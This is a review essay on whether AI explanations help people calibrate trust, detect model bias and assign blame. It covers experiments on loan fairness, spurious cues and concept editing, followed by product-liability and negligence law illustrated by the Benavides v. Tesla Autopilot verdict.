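Sources worked better in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Showing them without an explanation cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67% to 73%. Appropriate trust requires both changes, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to 77%.

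Contradictions in an explanation can also warn readers. One wrong answer claimed that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. But only three explanations were inconsistent, and the inconsistencies arose by chance, so those questions may have differed in other ways. An interface that highlights contradictions might help, since people still accepted most of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, but the experiment did not test one.

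Other designs are meant to make users weigh the evidence. In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, compared with 60% and 54% for people who saw only the answer. Both differences are in the desired direction, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements by 25 people, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

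The larger experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues was less encouraging. When its confidence was low, one version of the AI explained its two most likely answers instead of only its top one. People followed the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the AI only helps if people can then find the right answer themselves.

The same limit may apply to cognitive forcing, which *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes as interrupting people's quick judgements as they make a decision so that they think analytically. Palod and colleagues cite a test by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions with language models reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance.

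### Is trust the wrong target?

All these remedies aim at appropriate trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that this goal is too narrow for many real decisions. In its example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust was appropriate by the usual standard, but that is little help in judging whether taking the path was a good decision.

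Benk and Sokol borrow the distinction between small-world and large-world problems from decision theory. In a small-world problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, so researchers can say whether the AI was right and whether people should have followed it. In a large-world problem, some of these are unknown or impossible to know, and the person's goals may change. The AI may even change those goals itself, which would also change the standard for judging its advice. Experiments on trust usually avoid this difficulty by fixing the options and the correct answer in advance.

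They divide decisions into three levels: choosing an option, choosing a strategy for deciding, and working out what the goals and options are. Accepting or rejecting a recommendation involves only the first two. An AI that helped at the third level might ask whether the hiker cares more about speed or safety, and point out that turning back is also possible.

Benk and Sokol accept that well-calibrated trust is useful for small-world problems. They also admit that judging decisions by the process would make the injured hiker's choice a success, which most people would find absurd. They offer no experiment showing that people decide better with the kind of help they propose.

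Their criticism applies well to choices such as who should get a kidney. It is less convincing as a reason to stop aiming for appropriate trust, because large decisions contain smaller factual questions, such as whether the hiker's left path is shorter. Help with goals and options also creates new opportunities for misplaced trust. An AI that lists the hiker's options could leave out turning back, and people in the moral reasoning study noticed omissions less often than any other type of error.

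## Do human concepts help people find bias in a model?

An AI that refuses a loan could leave an improper reason out of its explanation. Supporters of models built from human concepts say such models make this kind of bias easier to find. If the model's reasons appear in human terms, a loan officer can see "gender" on the list and object, which nobody could do with millions of unnamed numbers.

This works only if the improper ground is among the concepts the loan officer sees and is labelled correctly. Leakage can make the label wrong. The officer also has to recognise the ground as improper, which is harder when a model discriminates through something that looks harmless.

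### A loan model biased against women

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared obvious and hidden bias in an experiment with 350 people in the United States. Participants read profiles of small-loan applicants, saw a model's prediction and judged whether each applicant would repay on time. The profiles came from a real lending website, but the researchers added an invented gender or university to each. They arranged the data so that women repaid on time less often than men.

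One version of the model used gender, a protected feature that US lenders may not consider. The other used the applicant's university instead. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so university was a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected one.

The researchers measured fairness by parity:

parity = share of women accepted / share of men accepted

Among the applicants each participant saw, the model predicted that 40% of the women and 60% of the men would repay on time, a parity ratio of 0.67. US anti-discrimination guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

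Some participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart of how much each feature counted for or against the applicant. After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the 0.8 test. Some of the participants who saw applicants' universities also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows how ratings and decisions changed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

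| Change | Rating of the model's fairness (1–5) | Share of women accepted | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: explanations added | −0.89* | −13 points* | −0.13* |
| Gender: bias disclosed to people with explanations | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| University: explanations added | +0.11 | −7 points* | −0.10* |
| University: bias disclosed to people with explanations | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
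| University: bias and link to gender disclosed to people with explanations | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |

Explanations exposed the gender bias when the chart listed gender but not when it listed university. The chart labelled the university correctly, but participants did not recognise it as a stand-in for gender. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to find discrimination in the charts.

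### Why explanations made decisions less fair

Even participants who could see that the model used gender accepted fewer women when they were given explanations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them. Participants' comments about universities fit this. Those without explanations relied on their own impressions (one had "never heard of Kenyon College"), while some of those with explanations adopted the model's view and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

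The scoring may exaggerate the problem. Participants could answer "neutral", and the researchers counted this as agreeing with the model. If the model predicted that a woman would pay late, a participant who noticed the bias and answered "neutral" was counted as agreeing that she would. Participants who mentioned gender when judging women tended to answer "neutral" or to predict that the woman would repay. Some of the 13-point drop may therefore come from people who were trying to be fair.

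Explanations also raised participants' estimated accuracy, by four points with gender and two with university. But the researchers had built the bias into the repayment records, so participants who followed it would score as more accurate. A lender with biased records could mistake the higher accuracy for evidence that the model was working.

Telling participants about the bias seems only to have undone the harm from explanations. People who had both explanations and full information about the university model rated it as less fair than people who had neither, but their decisions were no fairer (a difference in parity of 0.03, which could be chance). Everyone learned of the bias before the second set of applicants, so practice could also explain some of the changes between the two sets.

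### Cues that nobody suspects

The loan charts included the feature that caused the bias, but a model may also depend on a cue that nobody has thought to list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal such cues. They trained some models on images altered to teach a misleading cue. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto hand x-rays of the youngest patients, and the model learned to judge age by the tag.

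In the human part of the study, 200 participants assessed models that identified dog breeds. Only some had been warned about possible misleading cues. Participants saw a heatmap, a chart of how much different concepts mattered, the most influential training images, or no explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

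| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that saw concepts clearly rejected the flawed model, and only when participants were warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations they tested can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue but are ineffective for finding an unknown cue.

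The medians look slightly more favorable, since people who saw heatmaps or concepts rated the flawed model one point below the sound one whether or not they had been warned. Among those who saw concepts, the warning lowered both ratings by a point, so it may have made people stricter without helping them tell the models apart. But medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

The researchers also compared the models' concept scores directly. For concepts unrelated to the planted cue, they found no significant difference between flawed and sound models. Someone would have to think of testing "hospital tag" to discover that it mattered. When the cue was a blurred background, the concept method worked poorly even when they tested for it.

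Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to test whether explanations reveal unknown cues, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective. In *Clarify* (2024), 26 non-experts described the errors of image models in their own words and found previously unreported misleading cues in a well-known collection of celebrity faces. It may have helped that they were not limited to a predefined list of concepts.

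### Removing a concept from the model

Once people have found an improper concept, they can try to remove it from the whole model instead of correcting one case at a time. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) asked 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers to do this in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Each edited nine models trained on photographs with a planted cue. For one model, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test photographs of keyboards did not.

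The participants saw the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected class (such as "keyboard") and chose which to delete. Nobody told them what the cue was. They deleted between three and four concepts per model, in 34 seconds on average.

| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random deletions | 60.4% |
| People's deletions | 71.9% |
| Best deletions, chosen using test data | 74.0% |
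| Retraining on test-like photographs | 82.4% |

All 30 participants improved the models on average, so people can find a cue without being warned about it if it appears on a short list and is plainly irrelevant, as a cat is to identifying a keyboard. The loan participants had a harder task because it can seem reasonable for a lender to consider a university.

Deleting concepts can also make a model worse. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), six people deleted suspicious concepts from two kinds of model. One kind learns 100–200 concepts as image patches, and the other uses roughly 10–30 concepts described in words. One task for the models was to tell waterbirds from landbirds after training on photographs that mostly showed each in its usual surroundings. The other task used photographs from MetaShift, the source of the keyboard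 example. The table shows accuracy on whichever group of photographs the model classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

| Model and photographs | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted, then ordinary retraining | Deleted, then corrective retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Image patches, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
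| Words, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Words, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Deleting concepts helped the image-patch models slightly but harmed the word-based ones, perhaps because the word-based models had few other concepts to use. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used word-based models, but their participants deleted concepts only from the affected class. The researchers reported accuracy only for that class, so their figures would not show any harm to other classes.

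Ordinary retraining did not solve the problem, because the model learned new shortcuts from the biased photographs. After people deleted background concepts such as "beach" and "forest", the retrained model relied on "water" and "bamboo". Similarly, a lender who deletes "gender" and retrains on the same records could get a model that relies on whether an applicant attended a women's college.

Enouen and Galhotra's corrective retraining gives more weight to photographs that break the pattern. They make a shuffled copy of the data in which species and backgrounds no longer go together, then train a small program to tell shuffled pairs from real ones. Each photograph gets the weight

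u = η / (1 − η)

where η is the program's estimate of the chance that the pair came from the shuffled copy. Suppose it gives a waterbird on land a chance of 0.8, because such pairs are rare in the real data. The photograph's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A waterbird on water with a chance of 0.4 gets a weight of only 0.67. The method also adds unwanted backgrounds to some of the ordinary photographs, so that the background becomes a less useful clue.

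The results varied widely between runs, especially for the word-based model on birds. Correcting bias can also lower overall accuracy. When a language model chose which concepts to delete from a model of celebrity faces, corrective retraining raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, the method raised the model's score from 39 to 58, which is not much better than the 50 expected from guessing.

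### Finding gender bias in language models

Similar methods exist for language models, which have no built-in list of concepts. Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to name. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes a method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the features behind a classifier's answers and switches off any that are irrelevant to the task.

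The usual test is to have a classifier guess people's jobs from short biographies. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes the most extreme version, in which gender perfectly predicts the job in the training data, so a classifier could tell professors from nurses by gender alone. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), some of the features behind the classifier's answers responded to words about medicine or academia and others detected "he" or female names, so it is easy to see that the gender features are the ones to switch off.

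A more recent paper, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), reports a test of a faster way to select features in three language models. The method kept accuracy at predicting jobs about as high as SHIFT did, and gender could be guessed from the classifier barely better than by chance. But the researchers in these tests knew from the start that the bias concerned gender, so the tests show that people can remove a bias they already know about, but not that they would have found it.

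People may also keep a biased feature because it is relevant. *FIND* (2020) used crowd workers' judgements to switch off features in programs that detect abusive language. On average, the workers' answers led to the removal of 12 of 30 features, but gender bias unexpectedly increased. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about one gender, and a worker asked whether such a phrase suggests abuse may reasonably say yes. When one annotator removed every feature involving gender words, even useful ones, bias fell on nearly every measure.

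### Comparing a model's confusions with human categories

An auditor can look at which things a model confuses instead of checking concepts one by one. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) compares these confusions with a human hierarchy of concepts, in which "oak" and "maple" might both belong to "tree". A model's uncertainty between an oak and a maple disappears one level up, at "tree", but its uncertainty between a mushroom and an elephant does not.

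They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model is sure and rises as its confidence spreads over more options:

H = −Σ v log v

Here v is the model's confidence in each option. The model's confidence in a broader category is the sum of its confidence in the options within that category. The drop in entropy from one level to the next measures how well the human categories account for the model's uncertainty.

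Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% to three options, which gives an entropy of about 1.37 bits. If all three are trees, the probabilities add up to 100% for "tree", so the entropy falls to zero one level up. It doesn't fall if the options belong to three unrelated categories.

Boggust and colleagues first applied this to a model that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The model was confident in one class or one broader category in nearly half of its decisions, but those decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In half of its mistakes, it split its confidence among at least four unrelated concepts. It often grouped things by how they looked, so it could treat an elephant and a mushroom as similar because both are grey.

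Three language model experts examined older models such as BERT and GPT-2. They found some understandable confusions between jobs, such as journalist with photographer, and stranger ones, such as lawyer with painter. One model gave some probability to "professional" in all 4,994 examples about people's jobs. One expert suspected that this came from sentences in the training data such as "she is a professional".

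In the last case study, four experts in medical coding audited MIMIC-III, a dataset of hospital records for training medical AI, by comparing its diagnosis codes with the World Health Organization's hierarchy of diseases. They found few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, and two of them worried that a model trained on the data would do badly in specialist clinics. They also found too many "unspecified" codes, which a model could learn to overuse. The experts had no list of suspected problems, so their task was closer to finding an unknown bias than the tests with planted cues were.

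However, a mismatch doesn't show whether the model or the hierarchy is at fault. The photograph model confused sharks with whales. The hierarchy separates them as fish and mammals, but grouping them makes sense when the picture is tiny. The overuse of "unspecified" codes came partly from a flaw in the disease hierarchy, and the World Health Organization made later codes more specific. The study involved only seven experts and did not compare the method with other ways of auditing a model.

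### When human concepts carry human prejudice

Comparing a model with human categories cannot reveal a prejudice that those categories contain. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours knowledge that is easy to formalise and may reinforce dominant worldviews. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that the data from which a model learns its concepts can be biased.

A more general objection is that a model fitted to human concepts can inherit human prejudice and make it look normal. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which identical job applications received more interview calls under white-sounding names than under African American-sounding names. Suppose a company trains a model on its recruiters' past ratings of "professionalism" and "cultural fit". The model would learn to give lower ratings to applicants with African American-sounding names, and its explanation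 would be "poor cultural fit". Recruiters would find this reason sensible because they use it themselves.

In this case, the model's closeness to human reasoning hides the bias. An absurd reason, such as the typeface of the application, would make the recruiter suspicious. Working with the model could also spread the prejudice. Goyal and colleagues cite another experiment in which explanations from biased models led people to make less fair decisions, even after they stopped seeing the model's predictions and explanations.

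Models without human concepts can learn the same prejudice from the same records, so the objection does not show that they are safer. A named concept also gives an auditor something to test. The company could submit applications that differ only in the applicant's name and check whether the rating for "cultural fit" changes, which could reveal prejudice that reading the explanation would not.

An auditor can also compare acceptance rates between groups without knowing a model's concepts. The loan model's parity of 0.67 was low enough to raise suspicion in both versions. An explanation could help identify the cause of the gap, which that figure doesn't show. In the loan experiment, participants who saw explanations of the university model made fairer decisions once they knew about the bias. Participants without explanations did not significantly improve, even when they also learned which colleges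 were associated with women.

### Do people trust a model less once they notice its bias?

In the loan experiment, noticing bias had a limited effect on trust. When explanations revealed that the model used gender, participants' agreement that it worked well fell by about half a point on a five-point scale. Five other ratings of trust, including confidence in the model and feeling safe relying on it, did not change significantly. Yet these participants followed the model's biased predictions about women more often than people without explanations did.

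Trust in the university model fell more broadly after participants with explanations had learned of both the bias and the link to gender. They felt less confident and less safe relying on the model, and were more wary of it. Before that, explanations had only made the model seem more predictable, by 0.69 points. People who generally trusted AI more were more likely to think the university model was fair. Some participants still trusted it after learning of the bias, including one who wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

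People may also notice a bias and accept it for better results. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, had 1,326 people choose between pairs of investment models in a game. In one pair, the fair model earned 50% for everyone, while the biased one earned 40% for men and 80% for women, an average of 60%. Some participants avoided the bias, some considered only average returns, and some preferred whichever model had favoured people like themselves. Women chose the fairer model more often than men, and people tolerated more bias when investing for themselves than for a client.

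People also chose the fairer model more often when they read the returns in a sentence than when they saw them in a bar chart. Gaba and colleagues had expected this because written numbers make it easier to work out a difference, while charts draw attention to the tallest bar. In another experiment, they labelled one of the two models as biased, and people chose it less often even when it was the fairer one.

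## Does an AI's match with human expectations change who is held liable?

When a biased model leads a lender to turn down a good applicant, the fault may lie with the company that built the model, the lender that bought it or the loan officer who followed it. Supporters of AI that gives readable, human reasons say it makes fault easier to assign. This could mean that people will blame the right party or that courts will hold the right party liable, and one can happen without the other. Many people blame the AI, for example, although nobody can sue it. Public blame can still affect liability in American courts, because a jury of ordinary people often decides whether someone acted reasonably.

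### Whom people blame when an AI gives its reasons

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 Americans read about a company's AI that had rejected Taylor, a software developer, for a job. The AI gave no reason, cited a lack of experience, or said it was because she was a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and the company deserved.

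Participants blamed the developer, the company and the AI about as much when the AI cited experience as when it gave no reason. When it cited gender, they blamed the developer and the company more, but not the AI. The reason given accounted for 17% of the variation in blame for the developer, 8% for the company and 1% for the AI.

The other two experiments, with 406 and 538 people, were about a hospital whose AI gave low priority to an emergency patient with worrying symptoms. The patient either got medication after a long wait or died before seeing a doctor. People again blamed the developer more when the AI's reason was discriminatory, even when it was one that hospitals may lawfully use, such as race in kidney disease. The hospital drew more blame mainly when the patient died. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame the developer for how the system decides and the hospital for where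 it is used, because that is what each controls.

An unacceptable reason therefore increased the blame on the people behind the AI, but an acceptable one did not reduce it. The experiment with cats and dogs found a similar imbalance between strange and sensible reasons. This gives developers an incentive to hide unacceptable reasons. If a hiring model relies on gender but gives "lacks experience" as its reason, its developer would probably escape the extra blame.

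How much participants blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought software can be blamed at all. In their comments, 417 participants treated the AI as being at fault and 174 rejected the idea. Other things being equal, those who treated it as at fault gave the AI about 1.8 points more blame, and those who rejected the idea gave it 1.4 points less. People who blamed the AI also blamed the developer slightly more than others did.

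These results count against part of an earlier argument by the same group. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argued that because people blame others for acting on bad reasons, a machine that states its reasons might seem to deserve blame and draw attention away from its makers. In the later experiments, explanations did not have this effect. But those explanations were single sentences, and a chatbot that discusses its reasons at length may seem more like a responsible agent.

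### Does a good principle excuse a bad decision?

Keswani and colleagues claim that people forgive an AI's errors if its principles seem sound, and cite Phillips and Malle (2025), *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, as support. That paper reports three experiments with 3,596 people in which robots faced two conflicting norms and had to break one, so the experiments were about deliberate choices rather than errors.

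Suppose a care robot tells a man's daughter that he has fallen, although he asked it to keep this private. The robot could explain that it wanted her to know, or it could justify telling her by saying that his safety matters more than his privacy. Phillips and Malle found that justifications, which name the value an action upheld, reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did. This held even for people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice.

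This is close to reason alignment without decision alignment, and it is good evidence that shared values can soften people's reactions to a decision they dislike. People still blamed the robot for what it had done, but their belief that it could generally make trustworthy decisions recovered. The finding may not carry over to a program that misreads a scan, because a misreading upholds no value that the program could cite.

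No published experiment seems to have both varied how human-like an AI's reasoning is and separately measured how much people blame the user, the maker and the machine. The closest study is *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, which tested whether people judge a robot differently when it explains itself as they would. It identified five kinds of explanation: advancing oneself, advancing others, and doing what is good, logical or normal. Participants watched a robot do something morally ambiguous and give one of these explanations.

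When people saw the robot on video, a match between its explanation and the kind they favoured made no apparent difference. When the robot was in the room, people held it less responsible if it said it was doing what is normal, but only for behaviour that concerned freedom and oppression. People preferred to stay further away from the robot if its kind of explanation differed from their own, although the explanations had no significant effect on trust.

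People may also give a machine little credit for moral reasoning they agree with. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of advice on military dilemmas, some participants agreed with a robot advisor's recommendation but said they did not trust its moral reasoning.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Mock-juror studies come closer to a legal judgement. Legal scholars had warned that doctors who follow unusual AI advice would risk malpractice claims. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this warning on a sample of American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

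Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and her doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability for the doctor.

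In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose advised, doctor followed | Standard dose advised, doctor refused | High dose advised, doctor followed | High dose advised, doctor refused |
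|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults (2020) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults (2023) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a slip.)

The table shows that in 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had advised it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for doctors who gave the high dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the high dose raised the score by only 0.68 points. American mock jurors therefore gave more weight to whether the doctor had agreed with the AI than to whether the treatment was standard.

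In 2023, agreeing with the AI added 0.42 points and giving the standard dose added 0.29. People may have become less impressed by AI between the two studies, but the samples came from different survey companies, and the second study excluded nearly half of its American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

Participants in all four groups judged refusing standard advice more harshly than following it. For unusual advice, Tacconelli and colleagues found no significant difference between following and refusing. Doctors who follow an AI are therefore safest when it recommends what the profession already does. The experiments did not describe how the AI reached its advice, so they can't show whether human-like reasoning would protect a doctor further. Unlike real jurors, participants also didn't hear opposing experts or discuss the case with each other.

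Jurors may also be hard on a doctor who overrules an AI that turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The radiologist's defence was weaker when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, half of the participants sided with the patient. That share fell to a third among those who learned how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong, which suggests that evidence of an AI's fallibility can make a human's mistake look more understandable.

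A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, asked 282 people to judge a radiologist who overruled an AI's warning and concluded there was no bleed. According to Penn State, nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist looked both before and after the warning. The final reading was the same in both versions, so participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for visibly taking more care.

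### The safety that people are entitled to expect

Expectations matter more directly when someone sues the maker of a product. In the United States, many courts have used a consumer-expectations test, which treats a product as defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Many also use a risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. Few jurors have that kind of experience with cancer programs, so a court could well prefer the risk-utility test in such a case.

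The European Union (EU) has a similar standard. Under its new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The Directive explicitly covers software, and the injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

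Courts must consider how the maker presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and whether it continues to learn after sale. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so an individual buyer's unrealistic expectations don't count. Warnings alone do not make a defective product safe. According to the Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, discrimination and purely financial losses are not enough on their own to support a claim. The rejected loan applicant would therefore have to rely on other laws.

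The Directive also makes it easier to bring a claim about a system that nobody outside the company understands. If an injured person presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the injured person shows that whatever they cannot prove is at least likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

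The recitals mention machine learning as an example of complex technology. A program that records which features it detected and how it weighed them gives the injured person better evidence, but it could also weaken their claim to the presumption, because the company can argue that proof is no longer excessively difficult. An opaque program leaves the injured person with less evidence but a stronger claim to the presumption.

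An expectations test may also favour AI whose mistakes resemble those people make. Suppose two skin-lesion programs each miss ten melanomas in a thousand. One misses lesions that dermatologists also find hard, and the other misses lesions that any student would recognise. People prone to human projection would probably find the second program more defective. Yet it could be safer to use alongside a dermatologist, who would catch most of its mistakes. A risk-utility test could account for this, but a test based only on consumer expectations might not.

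### How "Autopilot" became evidence

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a company's own words can shape the expectations a court considers. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

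Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Tesla said McGee alone was at fault, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not given adequate warnings.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the total to about $243 million.

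The jury heard evidence about what Tesla had led drivers to expect. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that even using the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people (Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot*). Jurors also heard what Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said publicly about the system. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

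Benavides and Angulo had not bought the car or relied on its marketing. The plaintiffs argued that the marketing affected them through McGee, because a driver who thinks the car can handle the road is more likely to look away. The company's statements help show that it could have foreseen this overreliance. They are also relevant to what an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test partly because manufacturers help create those expectations.

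After the verdict, Tesla argued that it had been unfair to let the jury hear Musk's claims, according to Electrek (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in the summer of 2026.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, told the appeals court that the verdict would expand product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned. Failing that, they want punitive damages capped at three times the compensation, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The cap would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

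Nobody can tell how much the name "Autopilot" and Musk's claims contributed to the verdict, because the jury also heard that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for. The case also concerned what the car could do, rather than how it reasoned. But the same kind of evidence could matter if a company advertises a program as thinking like a dermatologist. If the program then makes a mistake that no dermatologist would make, the advertisement would help an injured patient argue that they were entitled to expect better.

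### Can anyone foresee an opaque system's mistakes?

Product law mainly concerns the maker. Claims against the doctor, driver or lender who used an AI usually depend on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Two American legal scholars argue that opaque AI makes negligence harder to apply.

Andrew Selbst argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that people who use AI to make decisions often cannot predict its errors or tell a bad recommendation from a good one, so there may be no moment at which they were careless. People also have limited attention, so it may be too much to ask a driver to supervise a car that almost never fails. If courts conclude that the user acted reasonably, the injured person may get nothing.

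Yavar Bathaee, in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), looks at a wider range of legal rules, many of which depend on what a person intended or could have foreseen. If even an AI's creator cannot say why it acted or what it would do next, these rules may fail to connect anyone to the harm. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale in which courts would apply the usual rules when a person supervises the AI or the AI is transparent, and relax them when it acts on its own or is opaque.

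One reply is that courts usually require people to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. A dermatologist may not know which melanoma a program will miss, but she knows that it will miss some. A formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 shows why this can be enough. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size.

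Suppose a program misses two melanomas in every thousand patients, and each miss causes $500,000 of harm. The expected harm is 0.002 × $500,000, or $1,000 per patient. If a dermatologist's own check costs $100 and catches half of the missed melanomas, it prevents $500 of expected harm per patient, so skipping it is negligent. If it catches 5% of them, it prevents $50, so skipping it is reasonable.

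Selbst's worry therefore applies most clearly when people cannot recognise the AI's mistakes, so it matters for liability how similar those mistakes are to human ones. If a program fails on lesions that any student would get right, a dermatologist can catch most failures by checking its output, and she is at fault if she doesn't check. She is less likely to be negligent if the program fails on lesions that she also finds hard, because checking would achieve little. The patient would then have to seek compensation from the program's maker.

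Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether a doctor also needs to understand the AI's reasoning. One side argues that a doctor who followed an opaque program cannot defend the decision in court, because she cannot show that the program's reasons were good. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* also warns that opacity makes it harder to establish what caused an error.

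The other side replies that courts ask whether the doctor acted with reasonable care, and that doctors already rely on technology they don't fully understand. Blackman and Veerapen mostly agree. They compare an opaque program to clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors weigh such recommendations against everything else they know about the patient, and could do the same with an AI's output.

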